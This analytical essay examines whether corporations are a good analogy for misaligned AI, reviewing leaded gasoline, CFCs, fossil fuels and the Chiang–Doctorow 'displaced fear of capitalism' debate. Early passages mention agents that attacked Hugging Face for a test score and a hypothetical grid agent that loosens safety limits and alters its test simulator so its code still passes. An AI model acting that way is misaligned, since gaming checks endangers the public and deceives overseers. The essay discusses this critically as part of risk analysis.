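Greed is harder to account for in the comparison, because an AI system might not have any. Stock options, which O'Reilly discusses, turn a company's goal into its managers' goal, but only because the managers already want money. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no money to gain and did harm in pursuit of a test score. Bad goals may usually take hold in companies through greed, but they may take hold in other systems without it.

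Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests is a closer parallel to AI than most corporate scandals. The company installed software in its diesel cars to recognize regulators' laboratory tests and reduce emissions during them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an AI agent manages the software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, and the risk of a disastrous blackout grows.

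Most corporate harm is more like the harm done by the cigarette companies, which served their owners, so it is weak evidence about systems that nobody controls. The online essay addresses this objection, arguing that a superintelligence aligned only with a small group would also be bad for humanity. That seems right, but it is a different danger, much closer to the corporate-power claim.

### Half-hearted maximizers

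Real companies also don't consistently maximize profit. They miss opportunities, keep loss-making divisions going because a founder liked them, and sometimes pass up money out of decency. O'Reilly's own essay includes a version of this objection, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who told him that people don't optimize but *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough. O'Reilly recommends that companies treat money as a driver treats petrol, as something needed for the trip but not the purpose of it. Many companies probably do this already to some extent, so their behaviour may be weak evidence about a system that did maximize one thing.

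Settling for good enough doesn't always prevent harm, though, because an optimizer that is far from perfect can still do most of the damage that a perfect one would. A factory that accepts 96% of the maximum profit would still produce 8 units, by which point the net gain is gone. It would have to accept 64% to stop at 4.

A goal can also go badly wrong if it gives even a little weight to the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent that receives even a small reward for an intermediate step may stay at that step forever. In an adaptation of O'Reilly's comparison, a driver earns 100 points for reaching her destination and 5 points for every hour at a petrol station. If each trip takes 50 hours, driving earns her an average of 2 points an hour, so she does better by staying at the station.

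### The good that companies do

Companies also feed people, make medicines and pay wages, which could reasonably count against the idea that pursuing profit is dangerous. But Marklund and colleagues show that an optimizer with a flawed goal can do real good if its abilities are limited by the right amount, a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. If our factory had room to produce only 4 units, it would do as much good as a taxed factory, and its neighbours might think that its goal was fine until it expanded.

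We would expect the good that companies do whether profit is a poor goal pursued by a weak optimizer or a fairly good goal. We can't tell which is true from their record alone, so we have to look at what happens when companies become more powerful. Even then it can be hard to tell, because governments often tighten the rules as companies grow.

Marklund and colleagues think very capable systems would be much worse. They argue that catastrophe comes from competence, since a robot acting at random will probably just fall over. They calculate that designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make a fixed goal safe for a very capable system, partly because the system can't bring about most of the outcomes people would accept. If it can achieve only one in a million of them, designers would have to list about a million to include one it can achieve.

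The proof makes some strong assumptions. In its main version, the system cannot infer anything about one outcome from learning that another is good, whereas a person who knows that you dislike floods can guess that you would dislike a tidal wave. Marklund and colleagues also consider a case where similar outcomes are equally good, and argue that the problem would probably remain. But they assume throughout that designers set the goal once and never revise it. They also acknowledge that most cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed goal have been harmless so far.

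### Why harm is not extinction

Even the worst corporate scandals fall far short of human extinction. In the example, the damage stops at 60 because an eleventh unit would lose the factory money. Killing the neighbours would gain the factory nothing and would make workers hard to find. Corporate harm is therefore much stronger evidence for the second premise of the risk argument, that the systems' goals will be bad, than for the third, that systems with such goals could prevail over people.

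One plausible reply is that companies do limited damage only because they have limited power. It relies on Yudkowsky's separate argument that AI could escape the restraints on companies, and corporate harm doesn't support that argument. Nor does climate change, which could kill a great many people without coming close to killing everyone, and which has been slow enough for people to argue about it for decades.

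Corporate harm shows that people can build something for a useful purpose, see that it is hurting them, and still find it difficult to stop. That is a good reason to take misaligned AI seriously, but it is almost no help in estimating how likely the worst outcome is.

### Whether the comparison backfires

Some people who worry about AI think the comparison makes others less worried. One critic argued in an online discussion that ordinary people complain about greedy bosses and unpaid taxes, but don't expect companies to overthrow the government or murder people who won't buy their products. They think the law more or less controls companies, so if they are told that AI is like a company, they will conclude that AI is a difficult but manageable problem.

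Another participant answered that the fossil fuel industry threatens society itself and that tobacco kills seven million people a year. Such harms are easy to ignore when they are slow and spread out, but harder to ignore for someone whose aunt has lung cancer.

The tobacco comparison may support the case for AI risk less than it seems to. Many governments have responded to smoking with taxes, warnings and advertising bans, and none has lost control of its country to a cigarette company. A listener could accept every fact about tobacco and decide that AI needs taxes and warnings too. Changing the listener's mind would require explaining why AI might not leave time for such measures, and the comparison adds little to that explanation.

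Both sides have little evidence about how listeners react to the comparison. It consists mostly of one person's account of their relatives' reactions and another person's guess about the public's. The comparison probably frightens people who already think companies are out of control, but it may reassure people who work happily for one.

Russell's more recent warnings avoid the problem by describing AI companies directly. In February 2026 he told AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). That summer he said that a chief executive who wanted to stop might be unable to, because investors would fire anyone who refused to release a new system before somebody had solved the problem of controlling it (Gardels, *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*). Russell added that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis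 Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did.

This is O'Reilly's point about executives, but it is less reassuring here because the people who are supposed to be in control say they can't stop alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back models voluntarily, so Russell may have underestimated how much freedom executives have. But those delays lasted weeks or months, and no leading company has yet tried to wait until the control problem is solved.

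## How long it took to correct leaded gasoline, CFCs and fossil fuels

People who find the comparison with corporations reassuring often cite the same products as people who find it alarming. Leaded gasoline poisoned children for most of the twentieth century, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, thinned the ozone layer. Both have nearly disappeared from the market, which suggests that people can correct the harm a powerful industry does. But this was *belated correction*, meaning that the harm was stopped long after there was credible evidence of it. How reassuring this is about AI depends on how long the delays were, how much damage companies did in the meantime, and what finally stopped them.

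### Leaded gasoline

In the early 1920s General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops fuel from igniting at the wrong moment, allowing more powerful engines. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1924 workers who handled the additive at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey fell violently ill. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80% of those affected had convulsions and five died. The producers briefly suspended sales.

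Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about the general public. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech from April 1925, in which he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed. The following month, the US Surgeon General held a conference on the additive and then appointed a committee to study it. The committee examined about 250 people, including drivers and garage workers, and after about seven months found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended that the government continue the research, but the government left most of it to the industry.

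The industry's leading scientist was Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. His laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). He cited the lead found in people who lived far from traffic, such as villagers in rural Mexico. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they had also been exposed, and Kehoe mistook their lead levels for natural ones.

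The geochemist Clair Patterson discovered the mistake while trying to measure the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept contaminating his rock samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory and began to investigate where the lead was coming from. In 1965 he argued that the typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount, which may have been an underestimate. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates that people before industry had blood lead levels of 0.016 µg/dL. American children averaged 13.7 µg/dL in 1976, according to *Diabetes and Exposure to Environmental Lead (Pb)*. The 1976 average is more than 800 times the preindustrial estimate.

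Patterson had shown that people were contaminated, but not that the contamination hurt them. Many public health experts still thought old paint was the real danger to children, and feared that a campaign against gasoline would divert money and attention from it. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless proposed limits in February 1972, reasoning that it did not need irrefutable proof. The agency issued a final rule in 1973. Ethyl sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1976.

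Convincing evidence of harm at low doses came only in 1979. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, measured lead in the milk teeth of children who had no symptoms of poisoning, and found that those with more lead had IQ scores about four points lower. They also did worse on tests of language and attention and behaved worse in class. In the 1970s US health authorities treated 60 µg/dL as the threshold for concern, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. They now use 3.5. In 1991 two psychologists who had been expert witnesses for the lead industry accused Needleman of scientific misconduct, and a university hearing cleared him the next year.

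The EPA's limits worked quickly. American children's average blood lead fell from 13.7 to 3.2 µg/dL between 1976 and 1994, and in 1996 the United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles. Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997, and the share of its children with more than 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8% to 25.7% within a year, as *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports. In 2002 governments at a UN summit agreed to phase out lead in gasoline everywhere. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

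McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated how much childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015. They used national blood surveys for people born since the 1970s, and inferred older people's exposure from how much leaded gasoline the country burned when they were young children. They used earlier research to convert blood lead levels into lost IQ points. By their estimate, more than 170 million people, over half the population, had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood as young children. The estimated loss was about 824 million IQ points in total, or about 2.6 per person, and people born in the late 1960s lost more than twice that average. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* also cites the 824 million figure.

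The total is approximate. The surveys began in 1976, so the figures for older people are inferred, and a blood test can't show whether the lead came from exhaust or paint. But the estimate also leaves out other countries and the deaths from heart disease that researchers attribute to lead.

### CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory but promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence became convincing. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage to the ozone layer.

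Progress then slowed until 1985, when British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, known as the ozone hole. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The original version required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century, too little for the ozone layer to recover. Governments strengthened the protocol several times, and CFC production for nearly all uses ended in rich countries in 1996 and elsewhere in 2010. Every country has ratified the protocol.

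CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so the damage continues long after production stops. The ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment, as summarized in the UN World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Companies still use some of the banned substances as raw materials for other chemicals, and more of these substances leak than scientists expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that these leaks, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

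### Fossil fuels

The correction of fossil fuels is unfinished, and Russell used this case to illustrate a machine pursuing a bad objective. By 1977, Exxon's scientists were warning its executives about potentially catastrophic warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested every projection they could find from the company's scientists, 16 in all, from 12 memos and papers that appeared between 1977 and 2003. They counted a projection as accurate if they could not statistically distinguish it from the warming that followed.

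Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. Because some documents contained several scenarios, Supran and colleagues also counted each graph or table only once, and 10 of 12 (83%) passed. When they allowed for mistakes about future carbon dioxide, 75% passed on either count. On average, the projections implied 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists' projections.

A vague forecast passes the test more easily, because wide error bars make it harder to distinguish from what happened. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated skill scores, on which a perfect forecast gets 100% and a forecast of no warming gets zero. The models Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves averaged 72%. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

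The company's scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000. That year its chief executive, Lee Raymond, publicly wrote that climate science was too uncertain to make "reasonable predictions". ExxonMobil responded to the study by saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" had drawn the wrong conclusions. It has also pointed to a New York judge's 2019 finding that it had not misled investors, although that case was about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules.

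Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported divestment campaigns, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the research by Supran and colleagues. This is a reason to check their work, but the documents are public and anyone can repeat the comparison. More importantly, Exxon's scientists published five of the 12 documents in the scientific literature, and academics had reached similar conclusions, so governments didn't need the company's memos to know about climate change. The study is good evidence that Exxon misled people, but it doesn't show how much sooner governments would have acted if the company had been honest.

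The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding international limits on greenhouse gases, but only for wealthy countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Global Carbon Project projected that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would reach a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly twice what they were in 1977.

### Comparing the delays

The times in the table start from a public or documented warning by scientists with relevant expertise. For fossil fuels, an effective end would mean cutting emissions to around zero after subtracting whatever people remove from the air.

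| Product | First credible warning | First binding limit | Effective end | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1925, Henderson's speech | 1973, US national rule | 2021, last sales for cars | 48 to the limit, 96 to the end |
| CFCs | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1978, US spray cans; 1987, Montreal Protocol | 2010, production for nearly all uses | 4 or 13 to the limit, 36 to the end |
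| Fossil fuels | 1977, Exxon's scientists | 1997, Kyoto Protocol, wealthy countries only | None yet | 20 to the limit, 49 so far without an end |

These figures depend on what counts as a credible warning. According to Supran and colleagues, the American oil industry's trade association knew about possible warming by the 1950s, which would make the delay about 70 years. For leaded gasoline, the first credible warning could arguably be dated much later. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* says there was no convincing evidence until 1979 that fairly low levels of lead reduce IQ. By that standard, the EPA acted six years before the warning was credible.

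But evidence was scarce partly because the industry had paid for most of the research. Kehoe insisted that critics prove the fuel dangerous, while his own laboratory produced much of the data they would have needed. If we measure the delay only from when the proof became convincing, a company can make its delay look shorter by preventing research into the danger. Henderson's warning is a better starting point, because he identified the danger correctly and the government could have investigated it.

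The end dates are also debatable. The last CFC factories shut down 36 years after the warning, but the ozone hole may not close until 92 years after it. Lead leaves the blood fairly quickly once exposure stops, but children don't regain the IQ points they lost.

### What correction required

Correcting these harms required people who could measure them without depending on the industry. Patterson discovered lead pollution while studying the age of the Earth, and the British scientists who found the ozone hole worked for a public research body. Independent measurement still mattered after the bans. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. Without those stations, the Montreal Protocol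 might have been failing without anyone knowing.

It also takes many years of data to tell whether a correction is working. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, which scientists attribute mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak, Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, said in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Comparing only those two years would therefore give the false impression that the treaty had collapsed. WMO has warned that the monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network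 shrinks* (2026).

Substitutes made correction much easier by giving some companies a reason to support it. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers began fitting widely in 1975 to meet new limits on other pollutants. So General Motors, which had introduced leaded gasoline, needed unleaded gasoline. DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it had good prospects of selling replacements. Many replacements were hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol again in 2016 to reduce them. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

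Solar panels and batteries have become cheap, but people use fossil fuels for so many things that no single product can replace them, and an oil company can't switch its business as easily as DuPont could. This probably explains more of the longer delay than any difference in the companies' honesty, since the makers of leaded gasoline also misled people and DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for years.

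Governments also needed the power to make companies stop. The United States had no agency with the EPA's powers until 1970, and the threat of penalties can't deter a company from selling a legal product. For CFCs, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a fund paid for poorer countries to switch. Companies could keep selling for longer where governments were weaker. Innospec, a chemical company that made tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Iraqi officials so that the country would keep buying it.

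Finally, the harm had to be slow and limited enough for people to survive their mistakes, and that was partly luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that manufacturers could have developed similar gases containing bromine, which destroys far more ozone per atom, instead of chlorine. He thought this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it. The warning might have come too late, even with the same corporate motives and the same governments in charge.

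### What the record suggests about AI

This history gives the deflationary argument real support. The companies involved were among the richest in the world and hired scientists and lawyers to defend their products, but they lost on lead and CFCs. Nobody had to abolish corporations or give them better values. The 1978 American ban on CFCs in spray cans also shows that a government can act on a theory before the damage is obvious, which is roughly what people who worry about AI want governments to do.

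These corrections took many attempts, though. The Surgeon General's conference failed. The EPA's first limits on lead were too loose, and it had to tighten them repeatedly, after the Reagan administration had considered relaxing them. Countries had to amend the Montreal Protocol, first to change its original limits and then to deal with the substitutes for CFCs. This kind of correction works only if people can try again after each failure, which they couldn't do after an AI takeover.

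Even for lesser harms, how much these delays matter depends on how fast the harm grows. If the harm from some AI system doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold in the four years between the CFC warning and the American spray can ban, and about 8,000-fold in the 13 years between the warning and the Montreal Protocol. The 48 years that the United States took to limit lead would be far too long. Nobody knows whether AI harms would grow this way, and governments might act much faster if they did, since a sudden disaster is harder to ignore than a slow one. But the history is reassuring only if AI harms grow more slowly than this or governments respond faster than they did in these cases.

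The alarming use also has a problem, because people remember these cases for how badly they went. A chemical that a company drops after it poisons rats never becomes famous, so a list of notorious products will make correction look slower than it usually is. The three cases also aren't fully independent, since the same General Motors chemist, Thomas Midgley, helped develop both leaded gasoline and the first commercial CFCs. But the list also leaves out harms that nobody has detected yet, which makes correction look faster than it is. The harm from leaded gasoline might have gone undetected for several more years if Patterson had found a way to date rocks that was less sensitive to contamination. So we can't estimate from these cases how often societies correct harmful products in time, but they do show that a society with capable scientists and a working government can still take decades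 to do it.

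## The claim that fear of AI is displaced fear of capitalism

In December 2017, Ted Chiang, the science fiction writer whose work inspired the film *Arrival*, offered an explanation for why people think AI would be dangerous. He argued that technologists who fear a world-destroying machine are describing their own industry without realizing it.

### A strawberry picker run like a start-up

Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's variant of the paperclip maximizer, in which an AI system that picks strawberries destroys civilization and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought most people would find this absurd and wondered why many technologists didn't. He concluded that they were used to organizations that behave this way. A start-up tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors, and may not much care who gets hurt.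 When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

Chiang found it odd that a machine could solve problems no human could, yet never stop to ask whether its plan was a good idea, as almost every adult has done. Psychologists call this ability to recognize one's own condition *insight*. He realized that corporations lack it too. The people in charge of them may have insight, but he thought capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and teaches them to let the market decide what is good. On his account, technologists who imagine a brilliant machine without insight are imagining something like the corporations they already know from work.

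Insight might not help as much as Chiang expected. He wrote that a superintelligent AI ought to realize that a planet of strawberry fields isn't in its own interest or anyone else's. But an AI that values only strawberries could examine its plan and correctly conclude that the plan serves its goal.

Chiang thought the people warning about AI were probably sincere. Facebook would have benefited if the public had worried about a distant threat from AI instead of about Facebook, but he noted that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang thought those who gave warnings had assumed that a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they had behaved that way themselves.

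Chiang made a broader claim in March 2021, when the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about the worry that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. In the transcript, Klein's *Ted Chiang* (2022), he replied that most fears about AI, and about technology generally, are "best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked listeners to imagine a world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people there would worry much less about a new technology, because companies couldn't use it to make their lives so much harder.

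This argument is persuasive about unemployment, but Klein had asked about extinction. An AI that killed everyone would harm a Dane with free health care as much as an uninsured American.

### Slow AI as a forecast

Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, used the comparison differently later in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, he called corporations very old, very slow AIs and used their history to predict what people would do with the new kind.

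Stross argued that a company, whatever it makes, must also bring in revenue or go bust. It usually does this by selling its product, but it can also change its surroundings so that money comes in regardless. Carmakers, for example, have lobbied for laws and towns that suit cars. Advertisers need people's attention, which is limited to 168 hours per person each week, so they try to learn exactly what will hold each person's attention. Stross predicted that political campaigns would use the same tools, and that AI would find persuadable voters and send each of them propaganda about the issues they cared about most. He thought Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done this in 2016, though how many votes the company changed is in doubt.

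None of this requires a machine with aims of its own, and Stross saw little evidence that humanlike, self-directed AI was coming soon. He called Musk's alarm "curiously mirror blind", because Musk's own companies could be described as maximizers of batteries or rocket launches. That is close to Chiang's point, but Stross did not use it to play down AI. He thought governments already struggled to restrain companies, partly because laws change slowly. For example, when the European Union's rule about cookie notices took effect in 2011, websites already had other ways to track people. He expected regulation to work even worse against true AIs, which he thought would change faster than laws could.

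Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, goes further than Chiang. In a Boing Boing post about Stross's talk, he wrote that business leaders were projecting their fear of the companies they nominally command onto computers. In *Machina economicus*, a 2025 post on his site Pluralistic, he compared chief executives to people who collaborate with alien invaders. A year later he debated Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and described their disagreement in another Pluralistic post, *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). He said he too was terrified of artificial lifeforms that had escaped human control, but that they already existed and were called limited liability corporations. He considered worry about intelligent AI a distraction at best.

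Doctorow also says that AI isn't intelligent and that current techniques won't make it so. His version of the argument depends heavily on this claim, which the comparison with companies can't support. If he were wrong about the technology, people would have two kinds of artificial lifeform to worry about, companies and AI. The results that AI has since produced in mathematics make his position harder to defend, whatever we mean by "intelligent".

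Doctorow likened Bengio's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. This would be a good criticism of someone who thought disaster was extremely unlikely and relied entirely on how bad it would be, but by Doctorow's own account, Bengio was very certain that AI was about to become superhuman. Doctorow also asked how anyone would know when they had lost the bet, since investors could always spend another trillion dollars hoping to create a machine god. That is a reasonable question for the people building AI, but Bengio was asking for precautions against AI.

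Doctorow ended by asking people worried about AI to first help him build open, auditable technology to defeat the corporations. If a godlike, evil AI still seemed to be a threat afterwards, he would help them fight it. This is a good plan only if they can defeat the corporations before AI becomes dangerous.

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Chiang and Doctorow both rely on what philosophers call a *debunking argument*, which undermines a belief by explaining why people hold it. Theirs runs roughly as follows:

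1. Technologists fear AI because of their experience of capitalism.
2. That experience would have made them fear AI whether or not it was dangerous.
3. So their fear is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

Arguments like this can be good. If your neighbour tells you it will rain tomorrow, you might take an umbrella. If you then learn that he dreamed it, his prediction is no longer a reason to take one. But that doesn't mean it will be dry, and if the weather forecast also predicts rain, you still have good reason to take the umbrella.

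Chiang's argument can cancel the evidence that technologists' fear provides, but it gives you no reason to lower your estimate of the risk below what it was before you learned of that fear. To use invented numbers, suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and then learn that many technologists fear it. If they were 60% likely to fear AI that is dangerous and 40% likely to fear AI that is harmless, your estimate should rise to about 14%. If Chiang then persuades you that the chance was 60% either way, your estimate should return to 10%.

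The debunking argument therefore leaves a belief unsupported only if there are no independent reasons for it. Grace's three premises are true or false regardless of who believes them or why. A critic could try to show that they are false, but that would not require explaining where the fear came from.

The second step of the argument is also doubtful. The economist Joshua Gans pointed out a problem with it in Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong*. If technologists fear AI only because they have a distorted view of corporate power, Chiang should have argued that companies aren't really so powerful, but he argued that they are. In that case, technologists have watched real organizations pursue growth relentlessly and escape control, which might be a sensible reason to worry about a machine that did the same.

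Other critics of AI risk have pointed to the culture the idea comes from. In his Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*, Maciej Cegłowski called the premise that an AI would want to improve itself the most "unabashedly American" of the premises behind AI risk. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, describes people who predict AI doom as an outgrowth of techno-optimism. Both may be right about the culture, but that wouldn't make the idea wrong.

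### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agreed that companies and superintelligent machines would have a lot in common, because both would optimize for one thing and disregard much of what people value. He noted that everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge.

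Alexander was puzzled that Chiang treated the resemblance between companies and AI as a reason to dismiss the danger. He compared this to arguing that stars are the real fusion power plants, so nobody will ever build a fusion plant on Earth. If companies do harm because they optimize for too narrow a goal, and an AI system might do the same, then the record of companies supports at least the part of the worry about bad goals.

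Alexander also showed how easy it is to find resemblances. He pointed out that James Watson and Francis Crick worked closely together and then announced that DNA consists of two intertwined strands, yet nobody thinks they were projecting. One of his readers correctly objected that comparisons like this can make a sound argument look silly too. The comparisons show that Chiang needed more than a resemblance to support his claim, but not that he was wrong.

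As a psychiatrist, Alexander was reluctant to diagnose projection even in patients he had met. He described people who hear a woman say her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing the children. He thought diagnosing a whole region of California was even riskier.

Some readers wanted Alexander to answer Chiang on AI itself. Alexander said he would if Chiang made an argument about it. One reader thought Chiang had made one when he wrote that superintelligence was so poorly defined that people could imagine it in almost any form with equal justification. Chiang's examples were a benevolent genie and a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans to understand.

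Chiang has a point that doesn't depend on where the fear came from. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only what a system can do, so any prediction about what it would want needs further premises. But not knowing what form a superintelligence would take is hardly reassuring. Even the mathematician might want to use the atoms in our bodies to build itself a bigger brain. Another reader of Slate Star Codex argued that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, assuming that most of them are safe would show a lack of imagination.

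In his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), Chiang questioned the idea that a machine smarter than any human could design a still smarter one, and so on. He compared this to the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang found this intelligence explosion less plausible the more he examined its assumptions. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to worry less about AI that is about computers rather than capitalism.

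### Gans's economic objections

Gans also complained that Chiang had misunderstood the companies. Chiang wrote that it was almost impossible to run an online business without Google, but Gans answered that plenty of businesses do. Chiang thought big technology firms escaped antitrust scrutiny because they didn't raise prices. Gans replied that they meet the usual criteria for monopoly in at least some markets, so they attract scrutiny that restrains them. Chiang also thought Facebook had no paid version without adverts because its real goal was to show people adverts. Gans thought the reason was that users wouldn't pay more than the adverts earned.

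Later events supported both Chiang and Gans. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so Chiang was right to be suspicious and Gans was right that the authorities would take an interest, though the ruling came almost seven years later. Facebook's parent company began selling a version of Facebook without adverts in Europe in 2023, under pressure from European regulators.

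Gans concluded that Facebook had found a balance rather than being obsessed with placing adverts. If so, Facebook is less like the strawberry picker than Chiang thought. But a company that cared only about profit would also strike a balance, because too many adverts would drive its users away. It would abandon that balance if doing so became more profitable.

### The defence that Chiang was writing about capitalism

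Some readers think Alexander and Gans missed Chiang's point. BuzzFeed had asked writers about the forces that shaped 2017, and Chiang chose Silicon Valley capitalism. He ended by asking companies to recognize the consequences of what they do, without abandoning capitalism completely. A commenter on Alexander's post summarized Chiang's argument as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) also read Chiang's subject as predatory capitalism.

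On this reading, the essay's criticism of companies works only if a strawberry-picking machine that ignores everything else is frightening, because comparing a company to a harmless machine would hardly be a criticism. Chiang would therefore be reversing the alarming use of the analogy, by using fears about AI to warn people about companies.

This fits most of the essay, but Chiang also wrote that the sincerity of people's fears "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and that we don't need to worry about Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The headline of Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* described Musk's fear of AI as a projection of his repressed terror of corporations, which is a fair summary of those passages. Chiang never claimed that AI is safe, but he did suggest that the fear of it deserves little attention, and his account of where that fear came from isn't enough to show this.

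### What would support or refute displacement

The displacement claim is partly about history and psychology, so we can test it. If technologists invented the fear by looking at their own companies, it should have started with them. Alexander replied that Silicon Valley became interested after Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time, had worked out the modern version. Bostrom's reasons weren't about business either. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes his fears, in their simplest form, as evolutionary, and reports that he sometimes compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate depends on a cleverer species.

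The idea also long predates Bostrom's work. Butler wrote in 1863 about machines that would dominate people, and the mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that Chiang quotes. Someone defending the displacement claim could reply that all three lived in capitalist societies, but if that is enough to explain the fear, almost everyone who has written about AI counts as a case of displacement, and no evidence about where the fear started could refute the claim.

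The relentless pursuit of a narrow goal isn't peculiar to capitalism either. In the myth of King Midas, a badly chosen wish turns the king's food to gold. Soviet whaling fleets, which worked to meet production targets rather than to enrich shareholders, killed roughly 180,000 more whales than they officially reported, even though they had little use for much of the meat.

If fear of AI were displaced fear of capitalism, we would also expect people who openly criticize capitalism to worry less about AI, because they have no need to disguise their fear. Chiang and Doctorow fit this pattern, but Russell and O'Reilly blame companies for serious harm and also take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* (2026), which a longtime fan of Doctorow's wrote after taking a course on AI safety, challenges his cynicism about the field. Some enthusiastic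 capitalists, meanwhile, don't fear AI. Doctorow mentions the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has called AI regulation a form of murder. But these are a handful of well-known people, and a proper test would ask a large sample about both subjects.

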